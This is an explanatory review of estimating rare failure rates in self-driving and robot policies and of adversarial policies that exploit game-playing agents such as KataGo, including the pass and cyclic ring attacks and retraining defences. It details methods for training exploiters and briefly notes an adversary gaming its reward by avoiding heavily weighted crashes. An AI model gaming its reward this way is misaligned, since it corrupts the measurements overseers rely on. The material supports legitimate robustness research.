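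One version of the training produced estimates that were too low. To reduce the variance of the estimate, the adversary received zero reward for an episode without a crash and a penalty for an episode with one, and the penalty was larger for crashes with larger weights. But when the adversary learned only from traffic it had generated itself, it could also improve its reward by no longer causing the crashes with large weights. The crash rate in the adversarial traffic rose during training, so the search appeared to be improving, while the estimated crash rate for ordinary traffic fell below the true one. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that makes an adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time.

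They then tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it. The estimated crash rate reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Testing in ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track. They used a simpler traffic model on the tracks because the full model would still have required about 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulation, so these crash rates leave out failures of its cameras and other sensors. P did not include weather either.

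A later project used similar ideas for training. University of Michigan Engineering reports that near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, and that training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance at the urban track by 90%.

### Failure rates for walking robots and trucks

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure whether training on risky situations lowers the failure rate under ordinary ones. They trained a network to predict which bumps and hollows would make a simulated four-legged robot fail, then used the network to collect training data for a second policy, the specialist. The final system uses the specialist when the predicted risk is high and the original policy otherwise.

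The original robot failed about once in 2,800 episodes on random terrain, and the final system about once in 6,800. Each estimate used about 120,000 weighted episodes. Training the original robot further on randomly chosen terrain barely changed its failure rate, from 3.58 to 3.57 in 10,000 episodes. Robustness therefore transferred to random terrain in this case, although the two training procedures also differed in settings such as the number of passes through the data.

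Much of the gain also came from changing when the system switches to the specialist. With the original threshold, six rounds of training lowered the failure rate from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000. Lowering the threshold, so that the specialist was used more often, then reduced the rate to 1.47 per 10,000 without further training.

Across 119,920 matched episodes, the final system succeeded in 681 where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded, a net gain of 346 episodes, or 0.29% of the total. But these episodes came from Q, which oversamples dangerous terrain. On random terrain, the failure rate fell by only 0.021 percentage points, so the unweighted count overstates the improvement about 14-fold.

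The same risk predictor determined which terrain the robot trained on, when the specialist was used, and which terrain appeared in the final test. If it underestimated the risk of some kind of terrain, the robot would have practised little on that terrain and the test would rarely have included it. The weights correct for this undersampling in the test on average, but a single estimate of the failure rate could still be too low, as in the example above.

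With a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, He and colleagues could afford only 50 trials. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, with 95% intervals of 6.2% to 16.7% and 1.3% to 6.6%. Because the weights were very unequal, the trials contained much less information than their number suggests. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ W)² / Σ W²,

which would be 50 if all the weights were equal. Here it was 12.4. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the same 50 trials, so they can't account for a kind of failure that never came up.

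In two other sets of manipulation tasks, the specialist alone failed slightly more often than the original policy, at 2.1% compared with 1.9% in one set and 16.3% compared with 14.4% in the other. Either difference could be due to chance. The two policies combined failed less often than the original in both sets, at 1.4% and 13.3%.

Some searches find rare failures without producing an estimate of the failure rate p. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding noise to the perceived position of a car cutting in front of it. In 2,000 simulations with random noise, the truck never crashed, which puts the crash rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. They then tried two learned methods of choosing the noise, with 300 simulations each.

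| How the noise was chosen | Simulations with a crash | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, rewarding likely noise and penalizing simulations without a crash. It caused a crash almost every time, but it kept repeating a similar pattern of noise that was extraordinarily unlikely under P. Diffusion-based sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the noise that brought the truck closest to the car. It found only nine crashes, but they were more varied, and the noise behind them was about as likely as ordinary random noise. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car.

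P is a bell-shaped distribution that gives every noise sequence some probability, so all these crashes are inside its support. They could still contribute very different amounts to p, because a crash that requires almost impossible noise would have a weight close to zero. Warner and colleagues compare the crashes by likelihood and severity but do not combine them into a failure rate.

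## Adversarial policies: opponents trained to make an agent fail

Feng and colleagues could estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic from crashes in adversarial traffic because they had a probability for every manoeuvre. In games, an adversarial policy learns whatever moves beat its victim, and there is usually no way to calculate how often ordinary opponents would play the same way. Its win rate measures how badly the victim can lose, but showing that the weakness matters in ordinary games requires separate evidence.

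### Holding the victim fixed

Two-player games are hard to learn because each player's best policy depends on the other's, which keeps changing. Gleave and colleagues removed this difficulty for the attacker by holding the victim's policy fixed. This is realistic for safety-critical systems, because developers usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

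In the full game, the probability T(s′ | s, a, b) of reaching the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. A fixed victim chooses b with probability π(b | s), so its choice can be averaged out:

T_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the victim's actions. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary is the only agent and the victim is part of the environment, like gravity or friction. If the victim has a memory, the memory becomes part of the state. The attacker can now use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and doesn't need to know π, because playing against the victim many times supplies the necessary samples.

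### Exploitability

Suppose the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(α, v) be the probability that victim v wins against opponent α, and let V* be the highest win probability that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. The exploitability of v is

E(v) = V* − min over α of u(α, v),

or how far the victim's result against its worst opponent falls below the best guarantee available. Any adversary that someone actually trains gives a lower bound on E(v), because the worst opponent does at least as much damage. In a symmetric game without draws, V* is 0.5, so an adversary that wins 80% of its games shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.3.

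An agent's failure rate on the training distribution can be a poor guide to its exploitability. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors against opponents that play rock half the time and scissors half the time. If it always plays rock, it never loses to them, but an opponent that always plays paper beats it every time. A policy that picks each move with probability 1/3 is unexploitable, yet it loses a third of its games against any opponent, including the ones above.

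In small games, a computer can find the most damaging opponent for an agent exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming and averages exploitability over all players. That average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many for an exact calculation, so researchers train an opponent instead, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

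A weak attacker makes the victim look safer than it is. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore trains three attackers by different methods and uses the result of the most successful one. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, checks its learned attacker on an auction where the exact answer is available, then applies it to one too large to solve. The attacker found nothing to exploit in the large auction, which the paper treats as a sign that exploitability is below what the method can detect, not as proof of an equilibrium.

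### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play over 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as its opponent, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

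In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker wins 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker wins 86% of the time without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over even though the two never touch. In a penalty shoot-out game, the adversarial goalkeeper also never stands up.

To check whether the runner was reacting to what it observed, the researchers replaced its readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical starting position. The blocker's body was still in the same place, so any physical obstruction would have remained.

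| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but almost never lost to the adversary. The runner therefore had the skill to win, and it fell because it could see the adversary.

In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary could not use this strategy. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

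Adversaries did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies than when they had humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues had predicted that a victim would be easier to attack if the adversary controlled more of the numbers in the victim's observation. The opponent's joint positions supply 24 of these numbers when it is humanoid and 15 when it has four legs, so the result is consistent with their prediction. However, the experiment compares only two body types, and a four-legged wrestler is also harder to topple, which could explain part of the difference.

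### Unfamiliar opponents and harmful ones

The victims had never trained against an opponent lying in a heap, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would make them fail. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the running game. In the penalty shoot-out they won 30% to 50%, but a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so some of those wins may be due to bad shots.

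Most victims therefore coped with unfamiliar opponents that were not optimised to beat them. The postures that make the runner fall are probably a small fraction of the unusual postures a blocker could take, so ordinary opponents, even clumsy ones, would seldom adopt them by chance.

The researchers also recorded 128 internal values, called activations, from the victims' networks at each of 20,000 timesteps against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, activations against the adversary were the least likely. Activations against the random opponent were only slightly more likely, even though that opponent almost never won in two of the three humanoid games. In humanoid sumo, even activations against normal opponents trained from other random seeds were as improbable as those against the random opponent.

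Unusual activations thus suggest that the victim is in an unfamiliar situation, but they poorly predict whether it will fail. A detector that flags improbable activations would catch the adversary along with many harmless opponents.

### What counts as in distribution in self-play

A maze generator defines the training distribution P and stays the same throughout training. In self-play, P consists of opponents that the training process itself creates. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three variants:

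- **Plain self-play.** One agent trains against a frozen version of the other, then they swap roles. An agent can overfit to its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones.
- **Fictitious self-play.** Each agent trains against the whole mixture of its opponent's past strategies, including some too weak or too strong to learn much from.
- **Prioritised fictitious self-play.** The agent draws past opponents from a pool but meets the more challenging ones more often.

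An agent's failure rate depends on which mixture the tester draws from, even if the agent and the pool of opponents stay the same.

A random test of the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked would use either the old opponents from training or new ones trained the same way from different random seeds. The second option resembles testing on new levels from the same generator. Even if one blocker in 1,000 behaved exactly like the adversary, the runner's overall loss rate would rise only from 47% to about 47.04%.

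Policies for simulated robots usually add random noise to every joint command, which gives almost any movement some tiny probability. Checking whether the adversary's movements are inside the support of the training distribution is therefore less useful than measuring how often ordinary opponents create the feature that causes the failure. The pool of old versions may include early ones that couldn't stand yet, in which case the runner had already met opponents on the ground. But none of them had learned to lie in a way that made this runner fall.

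These distinctions would matter much less at a Nash equilibrium, because no opponent, whatever its origin, could push the agent below V*. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. The runner and its normal opponent had not reached one, since a blocker could still raise its win rate from 47% to 86% by changing its policy.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The robots were far from expert athletes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether stronger agents are harder to exploit, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and the group is captured once the opponent occupies all of them.

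KataGo's neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, KataGo usually runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time, evaluating them with the network. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is rated more than 600 points above the top human player.

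The adversary is trained with a method called victim-play, in which it plays against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself and learns only from its own moves. A normal search would use the adversary's network to predict the victim's replies. Because the victim plays differently, the adversary's search draws those replies from KataGo's network instead. This requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

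Drawing replies this way leaves out the victim's own search. A second version runs a full KataGo search for every reply it considers, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues used the first version for their main results.

A new adversary would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo and have little to learn from, so training began against an early version of KataGo and moved to later ones as the adversary improved. In the second attack described below, KataGo's search was then gradually increased, up to 131,072 visits per move.

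#### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It takes one corner of the board and scatters stones through the area that KataGo controls. A Go game ends when both players pass in a row. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the scattered stones prevent KataGo's territory from counting.

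KataGo had trained under these rules, and no other set of rules was more common in its training. The win may still look like a technicality, because human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before scoring. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games and won the other three. After its final move, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted an average lead of 134.5 points, when it was about to lose by an average of 86.

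Wang and colleagues suspect that these games look very different from KataGo's self-play games. The adversary's own network predicted the outcome almost perfectly, so the outcome was not inherently hard to predict. The attack worked poorly when KataGo used search, winning at most 8% of games at 16 visits per move. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack altogether.

#### The cyclic attack

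The researchers trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule, and it learned to exploit a different weakness. The adversary builds a small group that looks doomed and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones. It then gradually encloses the ring from outside and captures it, although a human player could easily save the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

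The table shows this adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% interval is about 58% to 84%. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. If the players take each colour equally often, V* is 0.5, so the result at 4,096 visits implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

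More search does help in some positions. The researchers took ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, which was more than the pass adversary needed. Much of this compute went to running KataGo's search, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had in training.

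### Amateurs beat the adversary

Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic adversary against weak players and showed that it beats KataGo despite being weak at Go itself. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 as white. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it settled at about the level of a beginner.

The results form a loop in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A game is called transitive if players can be ranked so that higher-ranked ones beat lower-ranked ones. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, but Wojciech Czarnecki and coauthors had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. Ratings also rely on transitivity, since they predict the result between two players from their results against others. KataGo's rating was accurate for ordinary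 opponents but didn't predict its losses to the adversary.

The test against people was imperfect because the adversary's search assumed that its human opponents would move like KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary was already much less successful against some other versions of KataGo.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

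Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both are separately trained Go programs that play at a superhuman level in these settings. The win rates are low, but a beginner would normally win no games. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs repeatedly played different moves.

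People adapted the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a customised KataGo. Pelrine lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the program had enough points elsewhere, according to *Human games*, the project's page of game records. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move.

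Transfer was a few percent when measured by the adversary's win rate alone, but the weakness itself was much more widespread. Other players later used it to beat two more programs, FineArt and Sai. Transfer of an adversary's exact behaviour can therefore be a poor measure of whether agents share the underlying fault.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the programs share this weakness because their networks pass information between neighbouring points on the board. In a ring of stones, the networks may count the same liberties again each time the information comes round, which would make the ring look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed only in the colour or place of one or two stones, just enough to break the ring. The correct moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

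This is good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgement, though not that double counting is the mechanism. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu said people were still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### How often rings arise in ordinary games

Wang and colleagues describe cyclic groups as possible but "very uncommon in normal play". In the Go Magic interview, Wu said they were probably not completely absent from KataGo's training games, but very rare. The positions behind the cyclic failure therefore seem to have a low but nonzero probability under the training distribution, though neither source measures it.

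There is also some indirect evidence that large rings of stones were rare in KataGo's earlier training. KataGo's developer later began about 0.08% of self-play games from cyclic positions, which contain these rings, and the original adversary gradually stopped winning. Such a small addition should have made little difference if the rings had already been common. However, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new cyclic attacks still beat later versions.

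KataGo may have trained on many games with large rings of stones, even if such games were very rare. It trained on about 57 million self-play games, so if one in 1,000 had contained a large ring, it would have had about 57,000 examples. These could still have had little influence on the network, because a rule for counting liberties that works in the other 99.9% of games predicts results nearly as well as one that also works for large rings.

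The weakness would have been very hard to detect with ordinary testing. Suppose KataGo misjudges a ring in one game in 1,000, and the mistake turns a win into a loss in half of those games. Its win rate would be only 0.05 percentage points lower. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about four million games, even if KataGo's win rate without these mistakes were known in advance and close to 50%.

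Self-play makes the problem even harder to detect. Both copies of KataGo misjudge the same ring, so the attacking copy may not notice that it can capture the ring, and then the mistake doesn't affect the result. KataGo's win rate against itself also averages 50% however many mistakes it makes, because every game has one winner and one loser. A tester would have to count misjudged positions instead of lost games, using a stronger judge that doesn't share the weakness.

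Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, which gave it a long test on roughly natural games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their attack. The cyclic weakness therefore adds very little to the failure rate for someone who only wants to analyse normal games. It became serious when opponents learned to build rings on purpose, because this changed the distribution of games that KataGo faced.

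### Adversarial policies since 2025

Recent attacks are designed to find weaknesses with less human guidance. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, use one language model to write several reward functions for the adversary and another to choose the best after short training runs. In sumo, for instance, a reward function might give the adversary a bonus for destabilising the victim and a penalty for tilting over, instead of rewarding it only for winning.

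Jiang and colleagues' method then looks for critical states, where replacing the victim's action with a random one would lower its return the most. The adversary trains further with extra rewards for causing small changes in the victim's observations that lead to large changes in its actions. They report higher success rates than earlier adversarial policies achieved. A small change in an observation can still be very unlikely under P, so a subtle attack isn't necessarily one that ordinary opponents would produce.

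The adversary can also be a third party rather than the victim's direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains neutral agents in a shared environment to disrupt the victim, guided by estimates of how the victim values its actions.

Outside zero-sum games, a successful attack is harder to interpret. A driver can always harm another car by ramming it, even if the other car drives perfectly. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games for this reason. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) instead requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some policy of the other players. This rules out pure self-sabotage, because the adversary can hurt the victim only by behaving in a way that would make sense with some partner. Such failures are more likely to occur with ordinary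 partners, although the restriction doesn't establish how common those partners are.

To measure how exploitability changes as an agent improves, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against different versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers earned about 1.0 units per round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. More self-play apparently made Solly harder to exploit, contrary to what the KataGo results might have suggested. But the attackers were small networks, so some of the decline may mean only that Solly's remaining flaws were too subtle for them to find.

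In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) compared ordinary strength with exploitability in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game made for AI competitions. ByteRL, the 2022 champion, plays without search. Rubin built an agent that samples possibilities for the opponent's hidden cards, plans a whole turn and checks how the opponent might reply. Both players used identical decks, and attackers trained against each frozen agent on the same 32 decks.

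| Victim | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | About 50% | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled sets of hidden cards | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 sampled sets of hidden cards | 56.6% | 69.3% |

The matches against ByteRL used different settings from the attacks, including 64 samples for both search agents, so the two columns of results are not exactly comparable. Still, agents that were close to evenly matched with ByteRL lost far less often than ByteRL did to an opponent trained against them. Sampling more hidden cards did not give more protection, since the attacker did better against the agent with 64 samples than against the one with 16. The attack results are lower bounds on what a better attacker could achieve, and a more effective attack on search agents could close part of the gap.

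## Retraining an agent against the opponents that beat it

Developers who know which opponent beats their agent can retrain the agent against it. In experiments with simulated robots and Go programs, the retrained agent usually beat the old adversary but then lost to new ones. Retraining may also make the agent better or worse against ordinary opponents, though none of these experiments showed an improvement.

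### Retraining the humanoid runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the humanoid runner that falls over when its opponent is on the ground. They trained one copy against only the adversary, and another against either the adversary or the runner's normal opponent, chosen at random at the start of each episode.

Both copies learned to handle the old adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the copy that practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The copy with mixed training kept most of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. (The paper also gives the two starting figures as 86% and 47%.) Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the rise is about four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. However, it comes from retraining a single runner.

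If the two opponents came up equally often in the mixed training, the runner's average loss rate fell from about 68% to about 34%. A developer who tracked only this average would have seen it halve, although the runner had got worse against the kind of opponent it originally trained with.

The earlier experiment with a blinded runner suggests why ordinary play suffered. Seeing the opponent's position helped the runner against a normal blocker, but the adversary won by manipulating the same information. A runner that learns to rely less on that information will be harder to confuse, but it may react worse to a normal blocker.

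Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the old adversary had made it fall without touching it. Retraining may therefore have improved the runner by removing its tendency to become confused, but it left another weakness that was just as damaging. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so retraining had not created that weakness.

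A defence can look better than it is if nobody repeats the attack against the retrained agent. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) cites a study by Guo and coauthors in which retraining on a strong attack also protected agents from weaker ones. Guo and coauthors did not train new adversaries against the retrained agents, so their results don't show whether the same attack would have worked again.

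Czempin and Gleave also describe a defence for driving agents by Kuutti and coauthors that is meant to preserve ordinary behaviour. A car that acts as if every other driver will cause a collision may drive badly among normal ones. Kuutti and coauthors therefore trained the car against several adversaries at once but penalised it for departing too far from its original policy.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

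*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* argues that Go should be an easier place to build a robust agent because KataGo is already far stronger than any human and an adversary can only make legal moves. Go is also zero-sum, so a policy that guarantees the best result against every opponent can still play well against ordinary ones. The paper tests three defences against the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a large ring of KataGo's stones.

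To defend KataGo, its developer, David Wu, starts a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. Wu began with hand-made positions in December 2022, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other configurations that misled KataGo. According to the attack project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a fine-tuned copy of the original adversary could beat the updated networks. After five months of this training, a fine-tuned adversary still won 47% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

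Later versions of KataGo were trained more on rings. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%, but fine-tuning the adversary further raised it to as much as 92%, depending on how much KataGo searched. The table shows results at specific amounts of search. The last column compares the total compute used to train the adversary, including the network it started from, with the compute used to train KataGo.

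| KataGo version | New adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this. More search largely prevents this mistake, and the attack's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits.

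In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200. The researchers then fine-tuned another adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. The fine-tuning took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May version. They stopped while the adversary's win rate was still rising, because games against a KataGo that searches more take a lot of compute to generate.

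The large-ring adversary also won 35% of games at 65,536 visits against the December version, which it had never trained against. The adversary trained specifically to beat that version won 27%. KataGo therefore already had this weakness when Wu added the new positions, and practice on other rings had not removed it. The training fixed KataGo's play in the patched positions and probably in some similar ones, but it did not fix their shared cause.

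People easily recognise what these attacks have in common, so an amateur who has learned to defend against one kind of ring can defend against the others, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo seems to have learned something narrower about the particular shapes it trained on. The training may still have made attacks harder to carry out by hand. Kellin Pelrine, the expert who had beaten KataGo without computer help, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the newer cyclic attack against the December version at 512 visits, but only three to copy the large-ring attack, even at 4,096 visits.

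KataGo still played ordinary games at a superhuman level. The paper measures strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. At only 64 visits, the December version had an estimated rating of 3,951 and the May version 3,967, both above the highest human rating on record at the time, 3,877.

These ratings don't show whether practice with rings helped or harmed ordinary play, because KataGo had also played many more normal games and adopted a new network design since 2022. A fair comparison would need another KataGo with the same training except for the ring positions. Since those positions started well under 1% of games, any harm to ordinary play was probably small.

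### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The researchers behind *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also tried a defence with much more adversarial practice. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps:

1. Train KataGo against the current adversary until its win rate stops improving.
2. Train the adversary against the new KataGo.

After nine rounds of defence, they trained the adversary once more, so the final KataGo had never practised against the final adversary.

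In each defence round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the adversarial games supplied

18 / (2 × 82 + 18) ≈ 10%

of the training data. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often made KataGo much weaker against its old self, while a share of 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

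KataGo learned quickly, and at 256 visits each version came to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. The final version also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of games. Unlike the runner that forgot its normal opponent, KataGo kept training on games from every previous round, which probably helped it retain these defences. However, it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries were weak players that relied on a single exploit.

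The researchers tested the final KataGo against the last adversary in the series and two others that had no access to the intermediate versions. One, atari-adversary, was named after the Go term for stones in danger of immediate capture and started from an early adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. The other, stall-adversary, started from the original cyclic adversary.

| New adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute |
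|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari-adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Stall-adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

All three attacks involved rings. The atari-adversary won 13% of games at 512 visits even when it used no search itself, so it was not winning just by looking further ahead than KataGo.

At 4,096 visits, the last adversary in the series won 59% of games against the retrained KataGo, so the weakness was still there. The atari- and stall-adversaries had failed to find a way to exploit it, and a developer who tested only those two might have concluded that a moderate amount of search made KataGo nearly safe. The last adversary later beat earlier versions of KataGo from the nine rounds too. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had done poorly against those versions once KataGo used at least 16 visits, so a developer who stopped after one of those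 rounds might have thought the defence had worked.

Finding new attacks also took far more compute than defending against known ones. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo. In round 4, the adversary's training took 1,195 GPU-days and KataGo's took 8. A developer running many more rounds would therefore use nearly all the compute to find attacks. The paper suggests that attack methods requiring less compute could make it possible to train against a much larger variety of adversaries.

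#### The effect on ordinary strength

The final KataGo was somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, its estimated Elo rating was 5,017, which is far above any human's but 107 points below the 2022 version it started from. A gap of 107 points predicts that the stronger player will win

1 / (1 + 10^(−107/400)) ≈ 65%

of games, and the 2022 version actually won 66% of games between the two. The intermediate versions were slightly weaker than the 2022 version as well.

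The adversarial games may not account for all of this loss. During retraining, the researchers used only one set of Go rules and turned off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, such as handicap games and variation in the points given to White. They did not retrain a copy with these changes but no adversary, so the separate effect of the adversarial games is unknown.

Against the 2022 version, the retrained KataGo won 34% of games, 16 percentage points below the 50% expected between equal players. Even a perfect defence against rings could hardly have made up for this loss in normal games, because in the earlier example of rare ring mistakes, removing the weakness would raise KataGo's win rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The retraining therefore makes sense for someone who expects opponents to build rings on purpose, but not if the only goal is the strongest player in ordinary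 games.

The last adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which had been trained on hand-made rings and had a different network design. The two KataGos had learned to defend against different adversaries but still shared weaknesses, so combining their training games might leave some of those weaknesses in place.

### Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer

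If KataGo misjudges rings because its network passes information between neighbouring points, a different kind of network might not have this problem. The third defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* uses a 16-layer transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The researchers trained it through self-play, without any games from KataGo or positions chosen to contain rings.

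Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. The attack also worked on a small convolutional network (the kind KataGo used) that the researchers trained for comparison, so it did not depend on anything specific to transformers.

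The transformer even misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where the stones are fairly close together. At 512 visits, it gave White an 80% chance of winning in a winning position for Black. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White less than 2%. This is evidence against the idea that the network was simply too shallow to connect distant stones, although a much deeper transformer might still do better.

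The paper suggests that self-play itself is a likely common cause, since each player meets only copies that share its blind spots. As training continued, both the transformer and the convolutional network became stronger in ordinary play but more vulnerable to the original adversary. The Liar's Poker agent Solly, by contrast, became harder to exploit with more self-play. Improvement against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't reliably make an agent more or less exploitable.

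In ordinary play, the transformer was good but needed far more search than KataGo. The final transformer won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, the transformer's estimated rating was 3,974, about the same as the December 2023 KataGo at 64 visits. Much of that gap may come from the transformer's far shorter training, but the convolutional network trained for comparison also learned faster than a small transformer.

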